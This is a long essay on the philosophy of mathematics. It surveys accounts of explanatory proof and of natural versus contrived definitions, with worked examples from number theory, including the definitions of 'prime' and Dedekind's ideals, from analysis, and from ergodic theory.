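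Philosophers have tried to say in general which unifications are worth having. Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that we understand the world better when we have to accept fewer independent facts without explanation. But we can turn any finite list of axioms into one axiom by joining them with "and". Friedman tried to exclude this move with a technical definition of independence, but the definition had counterexamples.

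Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it and instructions for filling them. One blank might be restricted to chemical substances, for example, and another to numbers. Scientists can use many different collections of arguments to derive some of the statements they accept from others. According to Kitcher, the best collection derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, provided that the patterns strictly limit what may fill the blanks. An argument explains its conclusion if it belongs to this collection. Whether a proof explains therefore depends on the rest of the theory as well as on the proof.

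Projective geometry fits this account well, as Tappenden observes. It extends the ordinary plane with points at infinity, where parallel lines meet. Any two lines then meet in exactly one point, just as any two points lie on exactly one line. So exchanging "point" and "line" in any theorem, along with related words, gives another theorem.

In Pascal's theorem, a hexagon is drawn inside an ellipse or a similar curve, and the three points where its opposite sides meet lie on one line. Exchanging points and lines gives Brianchon's theorem, in which the hexagon is drawn around the curve and the three lines joining its opposite corners pass through one point. The same exchange turns a proof of one theorem into a proof of the other, and nineteenth-century textbooks printed the two proofs side by side. The definition of points at infinity allowed mathematicians to prove both theorems with one pattern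 of argument.

But we can also produce a single pattern with contrived definitions. Tappenden starts from two unrelated facts: a ball of uranium at extreme temperature never reaches a radius of ten metres, and actors who play opposite chimpanzees never win Oscars. He then defines three predicates, each with one clause about uranium and one about actors, so that a single general statement implies both facts. We now need one pattern instead of two, but we understand neither fact any better.

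Kitcher answered by admitting only projectable predicates, meaning those whose known cases support predictions about new ones. "Green" is projectable, unlike "grue", a colour word philosophers invented. Tappenden objected in 2005 that this idea makes sense for empirical predictions but that nobody had extended it to mathematics.

He later acknowledged that mathematical conjectures might provide a similar distinction. Leonhard Euler found from examples that 3 is a square modulo exactly those odd primes that are one more or one less than a multiple of 12. He found similar patterns for other primes, which together amount to quadratic reciprocity, decades before Gauss proved it. "Square modulo p" therefore supported correct predictions, whereas facts about milkshakes don't support predictions about Saturn. This helps where mathematicians can check many cases, but it isn't a general rule for excluding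 gerrymandered predicates.

Another problem with Kitcher's account is that mathematicians do not try to keep the number of patterns low. A new proof of quadratic reciprocity adds a pattern without adding a conclusion, so by his count it is often a step backwards, yet people kept looking for new proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) describes how Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu tested the account on three methods of proving theorems about real closed fields, which are number systems with the same basic algebra as the real numbers. The results contradicted mathematicians' judgments about which methods explain. Kitcher was probably right that a shared pattern of proof can be valuable, but counting patterns doesn't measure that value.

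### Explanatory proofs and explanatory definitions

Mark Steiner located explanation in individual proofs. He held that an explanatory proof depends on a property that distinguishes the theorem's subject from other members of its family. Changing that property should turn the proof into a proof of a related theorem.

The usual proof that √2 is irrational meets this condition. If √2 were a fraction a/b, then a² would equal 2b². But 2 appears an even number of times in the prime factorisation of a² and an odd number of times in that of 2b², so the two can't be equal. If we replace 2 with 5 and count fives, the same argument proves that √5 is irrational. The argument fails for 4, whose square root is the rational number 2, because 4 contributes two twos and the count stays even.

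Marc Lange doubts that all explanatory proofs have one thing in common. On his view, a theorem often has a striking feature, such as a symmetry, and a proof explains the theorem by deriving that feature from a similar one in the set-up. One of his examples is that if x + iy solves a polynomial equation with real coefficients, so does x − iy. We can check this by calculation, but Lange thinks the reason is that the rules of arithmetic treat i and −i alike. Exchanging them leaves the equation unchanged, so the exchange must turn solutions into solutions.

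Hafner and Mancosu challenge Steiner's account with a counterexample from real analysis, the theory behind calculus. D'Alessandro argues that quadratic reciprocity is a difficult case for Lange's account, which treats an explanation as the answer to a definite question that the theorem raises. With quadratic reciprocity, mathematicians felt that something was missing long before they could say what an answer would look like.

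Steiner and Lange also say little about definitions, which can contribute to an explanation. In *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, D'Alessandro and Lehet discuss another of Lange's examples. If you type the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator's 1–9 keypad, in either direction, and then type them in reverse, you get a six-digit number such as 123321. All sixteen such numbers are multiples of 37. Checking them one by one proves this but leaves it looking like a coincidence. The explanation is that the three digits are evenly spaced, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number then equals 1221 × (91a + 10d), which is a multiple of 37 because 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37.

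This proof suggests a better definition, one that keeps only what the proof needs. If we define the numbers by the even spacing of their digits, without mentioning the keypad, the same proof also covers 135531 (37 × 3663), whose digits 1, 3 and 5 do not form a line on the keypad.

Lehet (2019) argues in *Induction and explanatory definitions in mathematics* that definitions can themselves be explanatory. In her cases, the theory stays the same while mathematicians change a definition to bring out a feature that was hard to see. One of her examples is the derivative, which measures how fast a function changes. Students often learn it as a rule for polynomials that gives 2x as the derivative of x². The limit definition instead starts from the average rate of change between x and x + h. For x² this is ((x + h)² − x²)/h, which simplifies to 2x + h and approaches 2x as h shrinks to 0. The rule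 gives the same answer, but only the limit definition shows how that answer relates to change, and it also applies to functions that are not polynomials.

Her other main example is the CW-complex, a kind of space that topologists build in stages. They start with points, attach line segments by their ends, then attach discs by their edges, and continue in the same way in higher dimensions. For example, attaching the whole edge of a disc to a single point makes a sphere. The definition describes how to build the space, and topologists can use that description to work out what holes it has.

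Lehet's proposal fits the Legendre symbol better than Steiner's or Lange's does, because the theorem stayed the same while mathematicians found new definitions of the function. The proposal is less useful as a test, since several definitions of the same thing may each bring out a different feature, and Lehet allows a notion to have more than one explanatory definition.

### Is explanation objective?

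Some philosophers doubt that there is a fact about which proofs explain. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued that whether a proof explains depends on context. D'Alessandro's survey *Explanation in Mathematics* still discusses whether explanatory proofs exist.

Mathematicians disagree about which proof of quadratic reciprocity explains it, which gives the doubters some support. Some favour a proof by Gauss and Gotthold Eisenstein that counts points on a grid, while others favour one by Hilbert that uses algebraic number theory. D'Alessandro calls the first proof transparent because it presents a simple reason clearly, and the second deep because it derives the law from a distant source and places it in a wider theory.

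Two proofs of Pythagoras's theorem show the difference on a smaller scale. The popular one rearranges four triangles inside a large square to show that the squares on the two short sides have the same total area as the square on the long side. It is easy to follow, but it works only for squares. The deeper proof draws a line from the right angle to meet the longest side at right angles. This cuts the triangle into two smaller triangles of the same shape, whose areas add up to the whole. Each of the three triangles has one of the original sides as its longest side. If we draw figures of the same shape on those sides, their areas are in the same proportion as the areas of the triangles, so the two smaller figures add up to the largest. The theorem therefore holds for semicircles as well as squares.

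If D'Alessandro is right, people who disagree about such proofs may be ranking two real virtues differently. This would make the disagreement less worrying, but it would also mean that proofs can't all be ranked on a single scale by how explanatory they are.

D'Alessandro and Lehet hold that a piece of mathematics explains if it produces the right kind of understanding, so theorems and diagrams, as well as proofs, can explain. They argue that explanation is still objective rather than a matter of feeling, because understanding shows in what people can do, and human minds are similar enough for the same things to produce it in most of us.

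De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) propose a test of this kind in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*. They call a theory intelligible to a group of scientists if the group can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Whether a group passes depends on its skills, but is still a matter of fact. De Regt and colleagues designed the test mainly with physics in mind, but something like it works for the Legendre symbol. A student who knows that the symbol is multiplicative can tell at once that the product of two non-squares modulo p is a square, without finding a square root.

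Definitions can organise a large body of knowledge, and even a successful proof of an important theorem, without explaining why the theorem is true. One example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer check of many cases, using a theory that others had developed over a century. But the graph theorist Paul Seymour still wants to know the "real" reason why it is true.

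### Two questions to ask of a definition

We can judge many definitions without first settling what explanation is. It helps to ask whether many proofs rely on the same idea. We can test this by writing the separate cases back into a proof and checking whether it splits into separate arguments. Any proof about things that are milkshakes or Saturn has to treat the milkshakes and Saturn separately. In the calculation for 15 and 61, by contrast, we split and swapped the symbols without knowing which were 1 and which were −1. The proofs should also be about different things, since ten small variations on one theorem are weak evidence of unification. A logical inductor is an obvious candidate for this test because its many properties are supposed to follow from a single condition on traders.

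We can also ask whether a definition shows which assumption matters, by changing a condition and seeing whether the theorem fails. We can drop the keypad from the definition of the calculator numbers and lose nothing, but if we drop the even spacing, the proof fails. Similarly, the two definitions of "prime" are no longer equivalent outside the ordinary whole numbers, and the facts that number theorists care about most hold for primes defined by the condition about dividing a product.

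A definition can be widely useful without explaining the pattern it describes. Legendre's list of cases gave mathematicians a function they could use throughout number theory, but the list doesn't explain why remainder 3 on division by 4 makes a difference. Mathematicians had to replace q with q* to see that the exception is only a matter of sign.

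## Is the naturalness of a definition a fact or a matter of taste?

Mathematicians who call a definition natural usually mean that it picks out a class or function that matters in the mathematics itself, regardless of who studies it, and not just that they find it useful. If naturalness in this sense is a fact, they could all be wrong about a particular definition. But the word may express only a preference for the familiar. Philosophers have argued over the same question about ordinary properties, such as colours.

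### Green and grue

In the 1950s Nelson Goodman used the made-up word "grue" to pose a puzzle about prediction. Pick some time t. Things that someone observes before t are grue if they are green, and all other things are grue if they are blue. Suppose t is midnight tonight. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so our observations seem to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, those first observed tomorrow will be blue, which nobody expects.

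Goodman pointed out that how complicated a definition looks depends on the words we start with. We might reject "grue" because its definition has two clauses and mentions a time. But let "bleen" mean blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t, so for them the definition of "green" would have two clauses and mention a time.

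David Lewis looked for the difference in the properties instead of the words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, he held that every set of actual and possible objects has a corresponding property, so a teapot and a giraffe share infinitely many properties, just as two peas do. To say that the peas are more alike, we have to count only some properties, which Lewis called natural. The most natural ones would suffice to describe the world completely, and he expected physics to find them. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions are in terms of these. This gives an answer to the puzzle about "bleen", because the world, not our upbringing, determines which words we should start with.

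On the view that naturalness is objective, green would have been more natural than grue even if no intelligent life had existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes both this view and the opposite one, that people who call some properties more natural than others mistake their own concerns for differences in the world. Dorr and Hawthorne report in *Naturalness* that some philosophers are enthusiastic about Lewis's use of the word, while others are convinced that it has seriously harmed metaphysics.

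### Properties that cause nothing

Arithmetic has a counterpart to grue in Saul Kripke's operation "quus". In one version, quus gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if that sum is less than 57, and 5 otherwise. If a child has only done small sums, their answers fit "quus" as well as "plus".

Lewis's account is hard to apply to mathematics. Physicists look for properties that make a difference to what happens, and being a prime number doesn't cause anything. We can't find out by experiment which mathematical properties are basic, so we have no agreed starting point from which to measure the length of a definition. Lewis also held that properties that necessarily belong to the same things are the same property. Mathematical truths hold necessarily, so two definitions that agree on every whole number define the same property of whole numbers. We therefore can't prefer one definition on the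 grounds that its property is more natural.

But Tappenden argues that philosophers who want natural properties can't leave mathematics out. They use natural properties partly to separate laws of nature from accidental truths, and physicists judge laws partly by their mathematical form, such as whether an equation is linear. If we replaced addition with quaddition ("quus") in a law of physics, the result would still agree with the original wherever the sums were small. We could call it the worse law only if we treated addition as more natural than quaddition. So some mathematical functions have to count as natural, but Tappenden thinks we need detailed examples to tell which ones.

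### Two definitions of "prime"

His most familiar example is the word "prime". By the school definition, a prime has only trivial factorizations. By the other definition, whenever a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors.

For positive whole numbers, the second definition easily implies the first. The converse takes more work. Suppose p has only trivial factorizations and divides bc but not b. Then p and b have no common factor except 1, so Euclid's method of repeated division gives whole numbers x and y such that px + by = 1. If we multiply by c, we get pcx + bcy = c. Since p divides both terms on the left, it divides c.

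This argument relies on division with remainder, which isn't always possible among the numbers a + b√−5. To see what happens there, we can give each number a norm, a² + 5b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms.

1. The norm of 2 is 4. If 2 is a product of two numbers, their norms are either 1 and 4 or 2 and 2.
2. No number in the system has norm 2, because a² + 5b² is at least 5 unless b is 0, and then it is a square.
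3. One of the two factors therefore has norm 1, so it is 1 or −1. This means that 2 has only trivial factorizations and passes the school definition.
4. 2 divides a + b√−5 only if a and b are both even. It divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), but it divides neither of these factors. So 2 fails the second definition.

No number has norm 3 either, so by the same argument 3, 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5 have only trivial factorizations. So 6 factors in two different ways, as 2 × 3 and as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), into numbers that don't factor any further. Among the positive whole numbers, each number above 1 has only one factorization into primes, apart from the order.

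The second definition guarantees this. Suppose a number has two factorizations into primes, and p appears in the first. Then p divides the product of the primes in the second, so it divides one of them and must equal that prime. We can cancel the two and repeat the argument with what is left. If we knew only that p could not be factored, we could not conclude that it divides one of the primes in the second factorization.

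Dedekind recovered unique factorization by factoring ideals, his special collections of numbers, instead of the numbers themselves. One ideal, P, contains every a + b√−5 in which a and b are both even or both odd. It is prime in the second sense, because a product belongs to P only if one of the factors does. In terms of ideals, 2 becomes P × P, and 3 becomes Q × R for two other prime ideals. The two factorizations of 6 group the same four factors in different ways, as (P × P) × (Q × R) and (P × Q) × (P × R).

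Unique factorization therefore depends on the second property, which is why algebraic number theorists call 2 irreducible in this system but not prime.

The usual reason for not counting 1 as a prime is that 6 would then have a second prime factorization, 1 × 2 × 3, and the unique factorization theorem would need an awkward exception. A number theorist told Tappenden that this reason was not especially compelling. The better reason is that 1 is a unit, a number that divides 1, and modern algebra treats units and primes as different kinds of number. Among the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers, the units are 1, −1, i and −i.

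The case for the second definition rests on facts, in the sense that nobody decided that 2 should fail it in this system or that unique factorization should depend on it. But it is a case for using that definition in algebraic number theory. Tappenden accepts that the right choice depends on the context, and a pupil who will only factor whole numbers loses nothing by learning the school definition.

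### Real and nominal definition

Philosophers used to distinguish nominal definitions, which give the meaning of a word, from real definitions, which state what a thing is. In those terms, number theorists discovered what primes really are, while the school definition describes them by an accidental feature.

Real definition went out of favour in the twentieth century. Federigo Enriques's 1929 history of logic describes a gradual recognition that all definitions are nominal. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Robinson counted twelve meanings that people had given to "real definition" and recommended dropping the term.

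Tappenden considers this an overreaction and proposes a modest revival. He accepts that a definition assigns a meaning to an expression, not to a thing. He keeps mainly two items from Robinson's list, the improvement of concepts and the search for "a key that will explain a mass of facts". For him, the real definition of a term is the one that is central to the best explanations. The second definition of "prime" qualifies in algebraic number theory, even though it came later and few people learn it first.

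When physicists gave up the old formula for kinetic energy, we could say that they changed their minds about kinetic energy or that they gave the phrase a new meaning. The first description overlooks that the formula had served as a definition. The second makes the change sound like a matter of convenience, although physicists had deep reasons for it. Tappenden thinks the choice of description matters less than the fact that the change advanced knowledge, and he thinks the same about the change in the definition of "prime".

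The proposal's weakness is that it makes real definitions only as objective as explanations. If two proofs of a theorem explain it in different ways, as seems to be true of quadratic reciprocity, a term in the theorem could have two real definitions.

### Mathematical kinds

Corfield (2005), in *Mathematical Kinds, or Being Kind to Mathematics*, compares good mathematical concepts to natural kinds, such as copper or mammals, whose members share many properties for a common reason. He starts with two facts about the prime number 13: reversing its digits gives another prime, 31, and it is the sum of two squares, 2² + 3².

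The first fact does not generalize. Reversing 19 gives 91, which is 7 × 13, and the result for 13 depends on writing numbers in base ten. If we write thirteen in other bases and reverse the digits, we always get either a prime or one of the cubes 1 and 8. Corfield therefore defines a "cubeprime" as a number that is either prime or a perfect cube, and states the law that the reversal of thirteen is cubeprime in any base. The law has no exceptions, but he has to invent another word to extend it to eleven.

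The second fact leads to a theorem. The primes 5, 17 and 29 are also sums of two squares, but 7, 11, 19 and 23 are not. Every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so a sum of two squares can't leave remainder 3. Pierre de Fermat found in the seventeenth century that 2 and all primes that leave remainder 1 are sums of two squares. Gauss's numbers a + bi later connected this pattern with factorization. In that system 13 = (2 + 3i)(2 − 3i), so 13 is no longer prime by either definition.

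Most mathematicians would see the difference between these two facts at once, but they disagree about some other concepts, such as groupoids. In a group, such as the rotations of a square, we can combine any two members, whereas in a groupoid we may be able to combine only some pairs. Sequences of moves in a sliding-tile puzzle form a groupoid, because one sequence can follow another only if it starts with the gap where the other left it.

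Corfield describes three attitudes to groupoids. Some people regard "groupoid" as contrived, like "grue". Others compare it to "bush", a handy word that doesn't name a real kind, and value groupoids as an aid to studying groups. Still others compare it to "copper" and point out that groupoids appear in several theories of space and in crystallography. All three views assume that contrived concepts differ from good ones, and their supporters use mathematical results to argue about which sort the groupoid concept is.

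Naturalness might also be a fact that depends on our interests. A cook groups prawns and mussels together as shellfish, while a zoologist puts them in different branches of the animal kingdom. The philosopher John Dupré holds that both kinds of classification pick out real features, and that our interests decide which features we use. Corfield takes this possibility seriously for mathematics, but observes that one way of thinking about an object often fits much better than another and leads research further.

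### Prediction from cases

Natural kinds support predictions. A zoologist who sees an unknown animal suckling its young can predict a good deal about its bones and organs. Corfield finds the same kind of reasoning in Euler's work on the function sin x/x.

A polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is a product of factors of the form (1 − x/r), one for each root r. The function sin x/x is not a polynomial, but it resembles one in several ways, and its roots are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler guessed that it would factor in the same way:

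sin x/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

The power series for sin x/x begins 1 − x²/6. If we multiply out the product, the coefficient of x² is −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π². The two coefficients must be equal, so 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. This agreed with the decimal value Euler had already calculated.

The resemblance could have misled Euler. Multiplying sin x/x by eˣ gives a different function with exactly the same roots, so the roots alone don't determine the product. Weierstrass's later factorization theorem applies to all functions whose power series converges everywhere, and it includes an extra factor with no roots, which Euler's guess left out. Corfield concludes that functions with such power series were the relevant kind, as mammals were for the zoologist.

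Euler reached quadratic reciprocity by generalizing from cases too, and Tappenden uses this against a popular account of natural properties. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker holds that natural properties are, roughly, those that enter into causal relations, and that this is why they support predictions. Being a square modulo p has no effects, yet it supported Euler's predictions very well. So causation can't account for every successful induction.

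The success of Euler's predictions is good evidence that naturalness isn't only a matter of taste. Suppose he had instead used a property that agrees with "square modulo p" for primes below a million and with "not a square modulo p" for larger ones. All of his examples would have fitted it, but his predictions for the larger primes would have been wrong, whichever property he preferred.

The evidence is limited because mathematicians can only check numbers up to a certain size, and being small enough to check may have nothing to do with the pattern. Corfield gives the example of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes. By 2005 mathematicians had found hundreds of millions of its non-trivial zeros, all with real part ½, but he warned that this alone did not show that the rest must also have real part ½. Induction also can't help us choose between two definitions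 of the same class, because any prediction about whole numbers that succeeds with one definition of "prime" succeeds with the other.

### When "natural" means "familiar"

Mathematicians often call something natural without giving evidence of this kind. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and Illfoundedness in the Hierarchy of Large Cardinal Consistency Strength*, examines a philosophical claim that depends on the word. Set theorists rank theories by consistency strength. One theory is at least as strong as another if we can prove that the second is free of contradiction provided the first is. Logicians can construct pairs of theories where neither is at least as strong as the other, but many set theorists hold that all natural theories fall into a single line. Some take this as a sign that the line leads towards mathematical truth.

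People often dismiss the constructed pairs as unnatural because they use sentences that refer to themselves. Hamkins replies that Russell's paradox and Cantor's proof that the real numbers are uncountable rely on essentially the same device. He also suspects that the line is partly a product of how set theorists work. They created many of the theories by strengthening earlier ones, so these fall into a line. And their main methods of comparing theories can't, by themselves, show that two theories are incomparable, even if they are.

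He also objects to using "natural" for whatever mathematicians currently do. On the question-and-answer site MathOverflow, he has used standard methods of set theory to answer questions from other fields, and the people who asked have rejected the answers as unnatural. He thinks they did so because they didn't know the methods. Treating unfamiliarity as a defect would cut each field off from ideas it could use.

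In *Naturalness in Mathematics*, San Mauro and Venturi (2015) conclude from cases in set theory and computability theory that naturalness changes over time and is partly normative, so calling a definition natural is in part a way of recommending it. In *On the naturalness of new axioms in set theory*, Venturi (2019) adds that mathematicians use the word to tell colleagues which aspects of a subject should count as relevant. He expects small groups with the same training and similar problems to find more things natural.

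Kurt Gödel's remarks about sets show how such judgements can change. In 1938 he wrote that an axiom, that every set can be built up in stages by explicit definitions, "seems to give a natural completion" of set theory. He later favoured axioms under which extremely large sets exist, and called these the natural continuation of the existing axioms. Some of the stronger ones contradict the 1938 axiom. Venturi's explanation is that the concept of a set was never completely settled. An axiom seems natural when it settles the concept further in a way that fits the ideas guiding mathematicians' work, and those ideas change.

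### Does naturalness explain why a concept is good?

Even if there are facts about naturalness, they may not be what makes a definition good. In *Conceptual Evaluation*, Pérez Carballo (2019) argues against the view that corresponding to a more natural property is what makes one concept better than another for gaining knowledge.

Measuring naturalness by the length of definitions creates a problem. Suppose pain has a different physical basis in different kinds of creature, so that its physical definition is a long list of alternatives. The narrower concept of pain in carbon-based creatures would then have a shorter definition and count as more natural, but it isn't a better concept for psychology.

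Another problem is that good concepts help explain what needs explaining, and what needs explaining depends partly on what people already know. We would want an explanation if three sisters won the three prizes in a raffle, but not if three strangers did. Pérez Carballo doubts that natural properties alone could account for this difference.

His mathematical case concerns games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever. The first player wins if the resulting infinite sequence belongs to a set chosen in advance, and otherwise the second player wins. The game is determined if one player has a strategy that always wins. This idea has been very fruitful. For instance, if every game in a suitably broad family is determined, the corresponding sets of real numbers all have a well-defined length. The study of these games also connected two parts of set theory that had seemed unrelated.

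We can explain why a concept like metal is fruitful. Free electrons make metals shiny and also good conductors of heat and electricity, so someone who finds one of these properties can expect the others. No such mechanism connects the properties of determined games. If "natural" partly means "fruitful", calling the concept natural doesn't explain why it is fruitful. Pérez Carballo allows that fruitfulness may still be evidence of naturalness, and he has no alternative theory of what makes concepts good.

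His argument weakens Tappenden's position less than Lewis's. We don't need a general property of naturalness to explain why the second definition of "prime" is better in algebraic number theory, because the proof of unique factorization already shows what the definition contributes. The explanation for determined games would presumably come from other proofs. But we can no longer hope for a single explanation that works for primes, metals and everything else.

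### Naturalness as a mathematical question

Tappenden's general reply to such doubts is that mathematicians investigate naturalness by doing mathematics. Theorems about a function can settle whether its definition is artificial, but its two-clause form doesn't, as the Legendre symbol showed. A critic may say that these theorems show only that the definition is convenient, but the same could then be said of a chemist's reasons for classifying copper as an element. Tappenden admits that this won't persuade someone who takes that view of every science. He claims only that mathematics is on an equal footing with the other sciences.

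Hamkins is closer to this position than his criticism suggests. He wants mathematicians to replace "natural" with the exact properties they have in mind, and his model is Martin's conjecture in computability theory. One problem is at least as hard as another if an oracle for the first would let a program solve the second. Some problems can't be compared this way, but the ones that arise in ordinary work tend to fall into a line: the halting problem, then the halting problem for programs with a halting oracle, and so on. Martin's conjecture concerns operations that turn one problem into another, and it doesn't mention natural problems. The operations must be definable in a certain sense and must give equally hard results when applied to equally hard problems. Roughly, the conjecture states that such operations fall into a line.

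Hamkins also warns that we could ensure that natural theories form a line by calling only the theories that form one "natural", which would prove nothing. The same warning applies to Tappenden. It doesn't apply to the second definition of "prime", because Euclid had proved that ordinary primes satisfy it long before anyone thought about √−5.

A change of judgement does not always show that the judgement was a matter of taste, either. Number theorists revised the definition of "prime" after they found numbers on which the two definitions disagree, so they had learned something. But San Mauro and Venturi mention a harder case, Cantor's rule that two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members. An older principle, which they trace to Aristotle, is that a whole is always larger than any of its parts. The two principles conflict because we can pair 0, 1, 2, … with 0, 2, 4, …, which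 is only a part of it. Mathematicians have built a theory of infinite size on the older principle too.

We can prove that each principle has an unwelcome consequence. Under Cantor's principle, a set can be the same size as a part of itself. Under the older principle, a set can shrink when we merely replace its members one for one, as when we double every number in 0, 1, 2, …. No theorem determines which consequence we should accept in general. For a particular purpose, we may have a reason to choose. For example, Cantor's proof that transcendental numbers exist works by pairing off members and does not use the older principle.

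## How do mathematicians justify their definitions in practice?

Philosophers have looked for mathematicians' reasons for their definitions in historical cases, interviews and published texts, but most of their conclusions rest on case studies. D'Alessandro (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, warns that philosophers are drawn to famous or striking cases and may pick ones that suit their theories.

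### The condition the proof needed

Lakatos held that mathematicians often adopt a definition because they need it to prove a conjecture they value. He called such definitions proof-generated and gave uniform convergence as an example.

In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if continuous functions converge to a limit, the limit is continuous too. On the most obvious reading of "converge", this is false. The functions x, x², x³, … are all continuous for x from 0 to 1. The powers shrink towards 0 when x is below 1 but stay at 1 when x is 1, so the limit function jumps from 0 to 1.

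Let the functions be f₁, f₂, f₃, … and their limit f. The proof must show that f(x) is close to f(a) whenever x is close enough to a.

1. Choose n so that fₙ is close to f, both at a and at every x near a.
2. Since fₙ is continuous, fₙ(x) is close to fₙ(a) when x is close enough to a.
3. So f(x) is close to fₙ(x), which is close to fₙ(a), which is close to f(a).

Step 1 requires a single n that works for every x near a. For the powers of x, no such n exists near 1. To bring xⁿ below 0.1, we need n = 4 when x is 0.5, n = 22 when x is 0.9 and n = 230 when x is 0.99. The proof works if convergence is uniform, which means that for any margin of error, all the functions from some point on stay within that margin of the limit at every x.

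The proof that a limit of continuous functions is continuous needs uniform convergence, but the limit can be continuous without it. The functions xⁿ(1 − xⁿ) approach 0 at every x from 0 to 1, so their limit is continuous. But each function reaches ¼ somewhere in that interval, so the convergence is not uniform. A different proof might have led to a different definition.

Lakatos credited the concept of uniform convergence to Philipp Seidel, who analysed Cauchy's proof in the 1840s. Viertel (2020), in *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass's lectures*, notes that Weierstrass is usually named as its inventor, often because of an 1841 article. Lakatos may therefore explain why the definition is good better than he explains how it first arose.

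Another of his examples is Constantin Carathéodory's definition of a measurable set. Any set of points on a line has an outer measure, which is roughly the smallest total length of intervals that cover it. Two very irregular sets with no point in common can have a smaller outer measure together than the sum of their separate outer measures. Carathéodory called a set E measurable if, for every set A, the outer measure of A is the sum of the outer measures of the part of A inside E and the part outside E.

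Few people would think of this as what "measurable" means, but it gives additivity at once. Suppose F has no points in common with E, and let A be their union. The part of A inside E is E and the part outside is F, so their outer measures add up to that of A. The definition is also used to prove that a measure on simple sets, such as intervals, can be extended to a much larger collection. Paul Halmos wrote in his textbook that the definition's greatest justification was its "absolutely complete success as a tool" for proving this theorem.

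### Patching a definition

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, contrasts this method with changes that merely remove counterexamples. Euler conjectured that for any polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

One response, which Lakatos called monster-barring, is to insist that a hollow cube was never a real polyhedron and to redefine the word to exclude it. Another, exception-barring, is to accept that the hollow cube is a polyhedron but restrict the conjecture to polyhedra without hollows. Neither response considers how to prove the conjecture, so we don't know whether it holds for the remaining solids. In fact, it fails for a picture frame with bevelled sides and mitred corners, which has no hollow but gives 16 −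 32 + 16 = 0.

Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula begins by removing one face of a polyhedron and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This works for a cube but not for a hollow cube or a picture frame. A definition of a polyhedron that requires this step to work therefore excludes both.

### Randomness in ergodic theory

Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, agrees that proof generation handles counterexamples better than patching, but denies that it is the only good way to justify a definition. Her evidence comes from ergodic theory, which grew out of the physics of gases and studies the long-run behaviour of systems that change by a fixed rule.

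She chose the subject partly because critics had suggested that Lakatos's claims fitted only older mathematics, and ergodic theory dates from the 1930s. She also chose it because its definitions already seemed to be justified in other ways. Her study can therefore show that other kinds of justification exist, but it is poor evidence of how common they are.

Werndl examined the main notions of randomness in the subject: weak mixing, strong mixing, Kolmogorov mixing, Kolmogorov systems, Bernoulli systems and Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. Some of these have several versions. She looked for the reasons for these definitions in the original papers, later articles and standard textbooks. Authors often only hinted at their reasons, and many textbooks gave none. She found three kinds of justification that Lakatos had not described.

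A definition has a natural-world justification when it captures an informal idea that helps us describe or understand nature. For example, Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai introduced Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy to measure how random a system is. Suppose we observe a system at regular intervals with an instrument that has finitely many possible readings. The entropy is the highest average amount of information per reading that any such instrument could give in the long run. For tosses of a fair coin, it is one bit per toss. Sinai proved that even some systems that follow an exact rule have positive entropy, which was a great surprise at the time.

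Condition justification applies when a definition is equivalent in a natural way to a condition mathematicians already value. In Werndl's example, the condition is ergodicity. A system is ergodic if we cannot divide its states into two groups, each of non-negligible size, such that the system never passes from one to the other. In 1932 Eberhard Hopf asked when two copies of a system, running side by side, together form an ergodic system.

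Each copy can be ergodic without the pair being ergodic. For example, a clock hand that moves at each step by the same irrational fraction of a full turn is ergodic. But two copies of this hand moving together always keep the same angle between them, so a pair that starts close together never moves far apart.

Weak mixing is the property that answers Hopf's question. A system is weakly mixing if, for any two regions A and B, the chance that it is in A now and in B after n steps approaches the product of the two separate chances as n grows. We may ignore some values of n, provided they make up a vanishing share of all whole numbers.

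In redundancy justification, a definition improves on an accepted one by dropping a condition that the others imply. A Bernoulli system is equivalent to independent throws of a possibly loaded die. For systems that run in continuous time, Donald Ornstein first required this equivalence to hold for every interval between observations. He then proved that it is enough to check intervals of length 1, which gave a shorter definition of the same systems. Werndl does not think the shorter version is always preferable, because the longer one may be easier to understand.

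### One definition, several reasons

The same definition can have different justifications in different arguments. Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, for instance, is also proof-generated, and it is the only proof-generated definition on Werndl's list.

In the 1950s mathematicians suspected that some Bernoulli systems were essentially different, although a standard method of comparison could not tell them apart. Two systems are essentially the same if we can match their states so that probabilities and movements agree, apart from a negligible set of states. Systems that match have the same entropy. Tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of 1 bit and throws of a fair die have about 2.58 bits, so the two systems are essentially different.

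This proof works only if entropy is defined as the highest value over all possible instruments. If we had defined it by the readings of a single instrument, two matching systems could have had different entropies, because the matching may turn that instrument into another one. The definition therefore has one justification as a measure of randomness and another as a tool for telling systems apart.

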